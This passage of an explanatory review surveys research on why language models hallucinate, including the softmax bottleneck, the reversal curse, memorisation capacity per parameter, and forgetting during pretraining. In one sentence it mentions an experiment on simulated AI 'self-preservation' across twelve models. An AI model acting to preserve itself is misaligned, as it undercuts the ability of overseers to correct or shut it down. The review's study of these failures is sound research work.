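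These results concern reasoning from information the model already has, so they do not predict that a model will make up a birthday missing from its training data. The theorems also count any failure to give the right answer as an error, even the reply "I can't work that out." They show limits on what a transformer can get right, but whether it states a falsehood when it can't find the right answer depends on how it was trained to respond.

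### Too few dimensions at the output

A different restriction comes after the last layer, where the model compares its final list of numbers, h, with a stored list, w, for each token in the vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product h·w, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in h, so it cannot set all the scores independently. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2018), Yang, Dai and colleagues argue that natural language needs a richer set of distributions than this output step can produce.

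Chang and McCallum (2022) give the problem a geometric form in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. Word vectors often form approximate parallelograms, in which king + woman = queen + man. If the equality is exact, the scores obey it too, and therefore

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

A sentence that mentions a king and a woman could continue with either word, but not with "queen" or "man". The model should give "king" and "woman" 50% each. The equation rules this out, because the left side would be 0.25 and the right side zero. If the two correct words are equally likely and the two wrong words are equally likely, all four must get 25%, and the model chooses a wrong word half the time. It can reduce that risk only by giving one of the correct words very little probability.

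Unlike the composition bounds, this restriction can directly produce a false word. But it matters most when several continuations are right. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, so the model usually only needs to give one token the highest probability. Adding layers does not remove the bottleneck, because it comes after all of them, but a larger d loosens it. Written reasoning may help if the model chooses one option before it reaches the critical word.

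The softmax layer is also not unique to transformers. Yang and colleagues studied recurrent networks and found that replacing the single softmax with a mixture of several improved text prediction. Better prediction does not necessarily mean fewer false statements, and neither paper establishes what share of factual errors the bottleneck causes.

### Attention that misreads its input

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers can keep track of a single bit. The test texts consist of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit. After "read", the model must produce the bit that followed the most recent "write". A person could do this indefinitely by remembering one digit at a time.

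The transformers learned the task almost perfectly but still made occasional errors, especially when the spacing of the instructions differed from what was common in training. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no such errors. Changes to the training procedure made the transformers' errors rarer but did not reliably eliminate them.

Softmax attention gives some weight to every position it can attend to. If the relevant instruction scores 5 points higher than each irrelevant one, it gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any one of them. Together, 148 irrelevant instructions would match its weight. A model can compensate with larger score differences or by using position, but it has to learn to do so for lengths and spacings that are rare in training.

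Liu and colleagues suggest that such glitches could explain some hallucinations in which a model contradicts its own prompt. This is plausible for a wrong digit copied from a long document, but it does not explain invented facts, because the right answer in the flip-flop task is always in the text. A small transformer can implement the flip-flop rule, so the errors come from the solution that training finds and are not strictly a limit on what transformers can represent. This is one of the few cases where training falls short for a transformer but not for a simpler network. Writing out the current bit after every instruction would shorten the distance attention has to cover, though the model could still misread a step.

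### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues described a failure that looked like a basic defect of large language models. They fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as one naming a fictional person as the composer of a fictional work. When asked who composed the work, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Similarly, GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent.

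The reversal curse is more directly relevant to invented facts than the limits on reasoning are. A fact that appears many times in one direction in the training data may be effectively missing in the other, and a model that guesses instead of abstaining will state a falsehood. The singleton rate would not reflect this gap if both directions counted as one fact. Models can usually reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts.

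Later work traced much of the reversal curse to the order in which models read text during training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the curse by training models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed text. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. It completed lines of poetry about as well backwards as forwards. Since this model is also a transformer, attention alone cannot be the cause. The left-to-right objective and the way the data present each fact explain the curse better.

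### Transformers compared with other designs

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compares attention-based models with recurrent ones and finds hallucination in both. The two designs differ in which situations cause it and how easily particular kinds can be provoked. This suggests that attention is not the main cause of hallucination. If it were, models without it should hallucinate much less.

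That result fits the theory. Recurrent models must compress all earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, while transformers can access earlier text directly but may give weight to the wrong part of it, so both should make errors in processing prompts, but on different prompts. No design has an advantage on facts missing from the training data, and the effect of singletons appeared even in Miao and Kearns's bigram models. But the comparison of existing models is only moderately strong evidence, because such models often differ in data and training as well as architecture. A cleaner test would train several designs of equal size on the same text and compare their errors on the same facts.

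Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further and claim that hallucination is inevitable for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. Their argument uses the same diagonal method as Xu and colleagues and has the same weakness. Their proof that every model fails on infinitely many inputs also contains a mistake. They use the formula k mod (k + 1) to choose which model to contradict at input k, but this always equals k, so they contradict each model only once. Xu and colleagues' construction does not have this problem. If hallucination is inevitable whatever the architecture, that counts against blaming the transformer.

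### The argument that transformers must hallucinate

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take the opposite position, that hallucination follows from the transformer itself and that better data or training can hide it but never remove it. Their philosophical argument draws on Martin Heidegger, for whom people understand things through their practical involvement in a world, with a past, a future and things that matter to them. In a transformer, tokens relate only to other tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov call the resulting space of meanings "flat" and argue that nothing in it rules out a fluent sentence that could not be true.

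Ackermann and Emanuilov illustrate this with a prompt saying that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo, who lived some nineteen centuries later. A model may elaborate on the story because both names often occur near words about astronomy and philosophy. But they accept that the same model often gives the right dates when asked directly, and that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake. They attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning and retrieval, which they regard as filters over an unchanged structure.

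This reply weakens their case. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters but not its architecture, so if it teaches a model to notice the anachronism, a transformer can represent the relevant chronology. The reply also makes the theory hard to test, because errors count as evidence of flatness and correct answers as evidence that something is masking it.

A transformer can decline to answer, although Ackermann and Emanuilov say that it has no option to "suspend, defer, or decline" and must always extend the text. It does have to produce a next token, but the next tokens can spell "I don't know". On KGHaluBench, Llama-3.1-8B abstained far more often than Gemma-2-9B, even though both are transformers. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how much credit an abstention would earn, and the models abstained more often as the credit rose.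 They still answered too often. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute fluent falsehoods to four mechanisms: generating one token at a time, self-attention, the training objective, and fine-tuning that rewards complete answers. Only self-attention is specific to the transformer, since a recurrent network can have the other three. Their experiment with twelve models concerns simulated "self-preservation" under long prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of attention. To support their thesis, they would need to show that a different architecture, trained on the same text for the same objective, states fewer falsehoods.

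## Models trained from scratch on known facts: capacity and size

It is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training text by comparing released models, and even within one family, benchmark scores are a poor guide to how many facts a model can hold. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scores 63.6% on a world-knowledge benchmark, and the 7-billion version scores 48.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that this does not mean a model ten times larger can hold only 1.3 times as many facts.

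In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) list three reasons why a model may get a fact wrong: the fact was missing from its training data, the model saw the fact but did not memorise it, or it memorised a false statement. Researchers can tell these apart by training a new model from random parameters on facts they chose themselves. They can then change the model's size, its design or how often each fact is repeated while holding everything else constant, which makes this the cleanest test of whether size causes hallucination.

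### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Apart from the name, these choices carry about 47.6 bits of information per person, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The researchers trained transformers based on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and worked out how much each had stored from its loss on the words that carried facts. For a fact with M equally likely values, the calculation amounts to

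bits stored = log₂ M + log₂ q

where q is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct value. A birthday has 365 possible values, so a model that is certain of the right date has stored log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that gives the right date a probability of one half has stored 7.5 bits, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the calendar has stored nothing.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models' capacity grew in proportion to their size. They stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. Models recalled nearly all the facts when they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people in the training data, they could also answer questions about the other half.

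Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure, whatever its wording. A single pass through a web corpus may provide a million exposures to a famous capital city but only one to an obscure birthday.

In these experiments, architecture mainly affected how quickly a model learned facts and had little effect on how many it could eventually hold. After 1,000 exposures, Llama and Mistral also reached about 2 bits per parameter, as did a version of GPT-2 without MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately and that many researchers had considered the main store of facts. After 100 exposures, Llama and Mistral stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2, which Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a "gated" type of MLP that is harder to train. Removing the MLP layers from GPT-2 reduced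 storage at 100 exposures by a factor of more than 1.5.

Low-quality data did much more damage. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored about 20 times less of this information than it did without the junk text. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, it stored 3 times less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 exposures it stored 1.3 times less. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did no harm. Adding a special marker to the useful text, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

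The junk in this experiment was neither false nor badly written, so a model can fail to learn a fact it has seen 100 times even when its training runs correctly and its text contains no errors.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate model capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

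The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The biography models also had to learn sentence patterns and connect each name with its details however they were worded, and the 2-bit figure excludes this learning. But Allen-Zhu and Li still found about 2 bits when they replaced the biographical details with random codes, so learning language probably does not explain the whole gap.

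Training length may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. Their model with 6.9 million parameters had room for about 36,000 strings, and in a dataset of that size it would have seen each string about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li, however, doubt that longer training would have added much. Morris and colleagues attribute Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure to quantisation (rounding the parameters to fewer bits), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and tested quantisation separately. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

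*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter. These figures therefore depend on the data and training as well as the network. They are also lower bounds, because better training might fit more information into the same parameters.

The table applies the estimates to a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters that stores only birthdays, at 8.5 bits each. The figures extrapolate from much smaller models and exclude the capacity needed to store names.

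| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Birthdays stored |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, very long training | 3.6 | 3.0 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.6 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 820 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | about 0.05 | about 40 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, storing one more birthday takes about four parameters, so a large model has room for any particular date. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

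However, training does not reserve space for such facts. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that. Much of the text is repetitive and a model does not need to store it word for word, but useful facts such as birthdays still compete for capacity with product serial numbers and everything else on the web.

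### Mixture-of-experts models

Many leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each MLP layer with several alternatives, called experts. A routing function sends each token to only a few of them. The "size" of such a model can therefore mean its total parameters, including every expert, or its active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained mixture-of-experts models and ordinary, or "dense", models to memorise phone books that paired five-letter names with eight-digit numbers. They tested phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest for which a model could recall at least 90% of the numbers exactly. This size depended on the model's total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as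 many, even though most of its experts were inactive for any given token.

On a reasoning task, finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters did, and adding experts helped little. Jelassi and colleagues likewise found, after pretraining models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text, that scores on factual questions tracked total parameters, while dense models did better on commonsense and mathematics than mixture-of-experts models of the same total size.

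Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, stored just 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than dense models after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times less after 100. These results suggest that a network can be complex without being bad at retaining facts, since routing adds considerable complexity but reduces recall only slightly. The experiments did not test whether models with experts are more or less likely to guess when recall fails.

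### A challenge to the linear rule

Jelassi and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why a model's size limits how much it can memorise. A model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings. There are 2^n possible sets of answers to n yes-or-no questions, so cW must be at least n for the model to be able to memorise any given set. At a fixed precision, doubling the number of arbitrary answers therefore doubles this lower bound on the number of parameters.

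Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) nevertheless report in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that a transformer's capacity grows exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. They trained one-layer models on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest model that recalled every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

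Basareh and colleagues attribute earlier linear results to short training and limited tuning. This criticism has some merit. In 2024, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), that estimate assumes 100 passes through the data, but Basareh and colleagues note that Lu's models were still improving at up to 1,000 passes.

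The headline result does not count the parameters in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token. Each person or thing in these experiments had its own token, so the table grew as the researchers added facts. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of facts, N, and the width grows as log N, the table grows as N log N. The information in the facts grows at the same rate, since each answer is a choice among more tokens. The result is therefore compatible with total parameters growing linearly with the information stored. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, whose vocabulary stays the same size however many facts they learn.

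### The knowledge-graph experiment

Hron and colleagues measured hallucination in transformers they trained on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The models came in five sizes, from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters excluding embeddings, and the three datasets held about 6.5 million, 65 million and 556 million facts. Each fact appeared once per epoch, or pass through the data. Training lasted up to 200 epochs on the smallest dataset, 20 on the middle one and two on the largest.

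To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a predicate and had it supply the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair. The training data contained no examples of abstention, so the hallucination rate is an overall error rate.

On a fixed dataset, larger models and longer training both reduced hallucination. The largest model, after the longest training on the smallest dataset, still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen in training. Capacity helps explain the effect of size. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store only about one bit for each of the 6.5 million facts, so it could not have learned most of them. The largest could store about 500 bits per fact, which should have been more than enough.

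Much of the largest model's remaining error came from how the program picked its answers. Temperature controls how random each choice of token is, and at zero the program always takes the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the error rate from about 5% to 1.5%. But the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a particular paper.

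When model size and the number of epochs stayed the same, models trained on more data hallucinated more because they had more facts to memorise. In ordinary scaling laws, by contrast, loss falls as data grow. Hron and colleagues suggest that the results differ because ordinary text repeats facts and contains patterns that a model can learn without memorising each example.

Getting the rate down to 5% took a model about ten times larger than a widely used 2022 scaling law recommends for that amount of data, and so about ten times as much computation. Models also needed at least 20 epochs to approach their lowest rate, while developers at the time usually trained for one or a few. The errors that remained under normal schedules came from stopping training early, which developers do on purpose because it gives better general performance for the money.

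For facts missing from the training data, every model hallucinated at least half the time, and the rate eventually rose as training continued. Late in training, the models with 113 million and 404 million parameters trained on the smallest dataset also hallucinated more often on facts they had seen. Their training loss did not rise at the same time, so Hron and colleagues rule out a breakdown in training as the cause.

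The researchers also trained detectors to recognise hallucinations, either from the finished answer or from the model's internal numbers. Larger detectors worked better. Accuracy was misleading, because a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate if only 5% of answers are wrong. The researchers therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations caught. By this measure, hallucinations became harder to detect as the language models grew.

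That conclusion is less secure than the others because the measure depends on how common hallucinations are, although Hron and colleagues say it does not. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.5 when half the answers are wrong and about 0.05 when 5% are. Larger models hallucinated less, so their detectors' scores would have tended to fall even if each remaining error had been equally easy to spot.

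### Do models memorise too much or too little?

Hron and colleagues' models made errors on facts they had seen in training. These errors point to underfitting, since the models had not memorised enough. Lamba and colleagues list overfitting, or learning training examples at the expense of general patterns, among the causes of hallucination, but if it were the main cause, models should at least be reliable on facts they saw in training.

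Li, Consul and colleagues (2024), in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, tested whether memorising meaningless answers damages what an existing model already knows. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on a set of questions for 100 epochs, after replacing each answer with 32 random characters. The loss fell almost to zero, about as quickly as with the real answers. Afterwards the model's replies to unrelated questions were mostly unchanged. For example, it still said that cats should drink water.

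Li and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate because developers stop training long before the loss on individual facts approaches zero. Their experiment fine-tuned a pretrained model on a subset of a benchmark, which supports only the narrower claim that such a model has spare capacity for a small set of new facts. The researchers work for Lamini, and the same paper presents the company's own memory-based model. They also say that their results rule out missing data as a sufficient explanation, but this contradicts their own example, in which they accept that a model could not know a cheese dip's random product code if the code was absent from the training data.

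Overfitting is also unlikely at the scale of modern pretraining. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full and then began to learn more general patterns. Performance on new text was worst when the amount of data was close to the model's capacity, and improved rapidly beyond that point. Today's large models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues predict that a standard test based on the loss could not show whether such a model had trained on an average passage.

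Memorisation can still cause errors on facts the model has never seen. In the knowledge-graph experiment, extra epochs improved recall of known facts but eventually made guesses about unknown ones worse. This is overfitting, and it matters only when a model could have inferred the missing fact from others, which it can't do for a birthday.

### From small worlds to large models

These experiments show the effect of model size when the training data consist of clean, separate facts. Real training text repeats some facts often and others rarely, contains contradictions, and states the same fact in many ways. The largest model in these experiments had 1.61 billion parameters, and Hron and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently, for instance by inferring more of the facts they have not seen. The models also had no post-training, so the experiments cannot show what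 determines whether a chatbot guesses or abstains.

*It's All Training* (2026) moves closer to practical models by training general-purpose ones from scratch on entirely synthetic text. In each size class, these models stated a higher proportion of correct facts about Wikipedia subjects than models trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens of web text. This fits the earlier results on junk data and suggests that the choice of text can matter a great deal at a given model size. The scores do not account for abstention.

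Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested much larger models but gave up control over the training data. They asked 16 released dense models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the results against publication databases. Their formula for the quality of the references is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

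where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Quality rose with both size and topic frequency, which together explained 60% of the variation across the models and between 74% and 94% within each family.

This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which both parameters and exposures increased recall. But the number of works on a topic only roughly indicates how often a particular reference appeared in training, and each family included only three to six models. Smith and colleagues also told the models to provide only the list, which discouraged responses stating that the model could not provide ten real references.

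## How fabrication changes as training proceeds

When a finished model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and then lost it. To tell which, researchers put the same questions to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Outsiders can do this with the openly released Pythia and OLMo models. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, and the OLMo releases include both checkpoints and the exact order of the training text.

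If large models break down as they train, their recall of facts should weaken or become erratic during training. If they hallucinate because most facts are rare in the training data, recall should instead depend on how often each fact has appeared.

### Knowledge arrives late, and overconfidence comes with it

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies similar to those used by Allen-Zhu and Li. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and saw about 32 differently worded biographies of each of 64,000 people. The text always gave the person's name and the type of detail before the detail, so the loss on the details measured what the model had learned about each person. The researchers compared this loss with a "no-knowledge baseline", the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each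 city or employer is but nothing about any individual.

Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned the overall statistics, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the baseline for a long time before the model began to connect people with their details. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This suggests that a model has to be trained on the same person several times before it can learn that the details belong to that person.

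During the plateau, while the loss stayed flat, the model developed attention that links the position of a missing detail back to the person's name. Without that link, the correction after a wrong guess spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention weights copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. The three phases also appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network. How evenly the data covered different people had more influence than model size. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly.

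The researchers also tested each checkpoint on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Soon after the plateau, the loss on these people rose above the baseline because the model was putting too much probability on particular wrong details. Zucchet and colleagues call this hallucination and conclude that it emerges together with knowledge.

Their definition concerns confidence rather than the number of false answers. Suppose a birthplace can be any of 800 equally common cities. A model that gives each city a probability of 1/800 has a loss of 6.7 and names the wrong city 799 times in 800. If it instead puts half its probability on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly, its expected loss rises to 7.4, but it is wrong just as often. Models therefore give false answers about unfamiliar people before they acquire knowledge, and later in training they become more likely to repeat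 the same false answer.

The overconfidence persisted when the researchers gradually added people to the training population. But the model was still less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had, so its probabilities helped somewhat in detecting fabrication. Unseen people are also a reasonable stand-in for obscure ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, found that language models treat them much like rare real ones.

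When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on new people only, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention stayed stable, and a small network without attention showed the same collapse. New name-to-detail associations probably overwrite old ones in the MLP layers. Further training on people already in the model's training data was harmless. In a population where 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else, extra training on the others raised recall of them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

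### What one exposure adds and how it fades

Ordinary pretraining mixes old and new facts, so forgetting should be milder. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured forgetting in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They wrote 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, and resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted some passages once, some ten times at 100-step intervals, and some ten times in different words. After every step, they recorded the log probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences.

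Each exposure produced an immediate rise, which then faded until the next one. The share of the gain that survives t steps after the last peak is

R(t) = (log p at t − log p before the first exposure) / (log p at the peak − log p before the first exposure)

and it fell in a regular way:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For repeated passages, the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens lost about a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000 (a ≈ 0.25). Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although their formula describes a logarithmic decline. Identical repeats raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but their gain faded faster, and the two were at a similar level by the end of the measurements.

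The larger model gained more from each exposure, but later checkpoints gained the same amount as earlier ones. This is evidence against the idea that long training degrades a network, since a deteriorating model should get worse at absorbing new facts. The one erratic case was the smaller model at its earliest checkpoint, where probabilities fluctuated too much for the formula to fit. They had stabilized by 500 billion tokens.

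Extending the fitted line to zero gives the amount of further training after which the gain is gone. The table converts the published logarithms into tokens. Its figures are for the checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens, tested with sentences taken word for word from the passages.

| Model | Sequences per batch | Gain gone after, identical repeats | Gain gone after, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
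| OLMo-7B | 2,048 | 105 billion tokens | 234 billion tokens |
| OLMo-7B | 128 | 2.8 billion tokens | 2.8 billion tokens |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 40 billion tokens | 13 billion tokens |

A batch is the set of text sequences that the training program processes before each adjustment of the parameters. Smaller batches gave a larger gain per exposure but much faster forgetting per token, partly because the program adjusts the parameters 16 times as often for the same amount of text. The gain from identical repeats lasted about 25,000 adjustments with large batches and 11,000 with small ones. The comparison between model sizes is less reliable because OLMo's two sizes normally train at different learning rates, which set how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and Chang and colleagues found that the learning rate also affects forgetting.

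They infer a "learnability threshold", which is the time a fact's gain takes to vanish. If the fact comes up at longer intervals, the gains never add up and the model never learns it, however long training lasts. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 14 times, evenly spaced, in 1.5 trillion tokens of text. This number is only a rough guide, because the researchers followed the models for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, after the last exposure, and the threshold is some 17 times longer than that. They also measured probabilities and did not check what the models would write.

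Still, the experiment identifies forgetting as a source of error that the singleton bound leaves out. The memoriser in Kalai and colleagues' proof keeps every answer it has seen once, whereas a real model trained on a birthday can assign it slightly more probability for a while and then lose almost all of that gain.

### Do hallucinations swing during training?

Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detox*, come closest to claiming that training itself is unstable. They tested 16 Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 evenly spaced training checkpoints. Their measures included the hallucination benchmark HaluEval and SelfCheckGPT, which scores how much a model contradicts itself across repeated answers to the same prompt. Scores went up and down from the first checkpoint to the last, even after the training loss levelled off. Size made almost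 no difference to self-contradiction. The researchers conclude that a low loss does not guarantee a reliable model and that scaling alone will not fix the problem.

Self-contradiction is a poor measure of truth because a model that consistently repeats one falsehood scores well. Noise is a larger problem. Even if a model's true accuracy stayed at 30%, its score on fresh sets of 1,000 questions would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues plot a standard deviation around each curve but do not compare the swings in the curves with the differences between repeated training runs of the same model.

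Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide part of that comparison in *PolyPythias*, for which they trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. A seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had loss spikes. But the models often disagreed on individual questions. On two of the tests, their agreement settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two equally accurate runs can therefore get different questions right, so a changed answer to a particular question is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

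*Signal and Noise* (2025) examined ten runs of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that benchmarks whose scores jump between checkpoints are largely the same ones whose scores vary with the random seed. Much of the swinging therefore seems to depend on the test. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly reports that models usually oscillated between the more common and the less common answer on yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ, so OLMo's developers dropped these from their evaluations. None of these studies reran the hallucination measures that Mohammadzadeh and colleagues used, so some of the swings may be real, but there is no good evidence yet that they exceed the noise.

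### Dropping the unstable parts

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, Sensitivity Dropout. It works on the list of numbers that the model's second-to-last layer produces for a text. For each position i in that list, the method calculates

V(i) = variance of e(i) × sum of |e(i) at this checkpoint − e(i) at the one before|

over the last few checkpoints, where e(i) is the number at that position. It then switches off the 20% of positions with the highest V until three more checkpoints have passed, and repeats the selection. The idea is that these positions drive the swings, so the model should learn to manage without them.

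The main evidence is that switching off unstable positions lowered EigenScore more than switching off random ones. EigenScore measures how widely the internal representations of ten answers to one prompt spread out. However, V favours positions with large values, and these may contribute most to the spread. Switching them off could therefore lower the score without making any answer more accurate.

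Because of cost, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tested the method only by training existing models further, so it has not yet been shown to stabilise pretraining. After further training of Llama 3.1 8B on text about Wikipedia subjects, FactScore, which estimates the share of supported claims in generated text, was 0.44 with the method and 0.39 without it. All three HaluEval scores were the same with and without it. The claimed improvement of "up to 17%" in reliability matches a fall in the randomness of the model's word choices, which shows greater confidence but is little evidence of truth. After training on medical questions, the same model scored 0.42 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the method and 0.64 with normal training. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the method leaves other abilities intact, although after training on computer code it preserved commonsense reasoning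 much better than normal training did.

### Faulty training or too few exposures

Recent studies of OLMo checkpoints favour the rarity explanation. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early and strengthens with training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints. When the answer was a person's name, the correct name was among the model's ten most likely candidates fairly early, but the model took longer to rank it first. Until then, always picking the top candidate would produce a plausible wrong name, even though the model was learning normally.

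For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities (people, places and things) mentioned in every passage of Wikipedia, then trained 12 models on it, so they could match each change in recall to the text the model had just been trained on. The models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, and both happened more often with frequent facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) points out that the change in accuracy equals the share of questions newly answered correctly minus the share newly lost, so a steady average can hide this turnover. The best LMEnt models correctly answered 66% of questions about pairs of entities that Wikipedia often mentions together, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models did better mainly on the frequent pairs.

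Most of this looks like ordinary learning from too few exposures. Forgetting, though, is a weakness of the training method, since the training text contained the fact and the model may have had the capacity to store it. It is not an error in the training run, because it would also happen on hardware that worked correctly. More exposures, more varied wording or larger batches might reduce forgetting.

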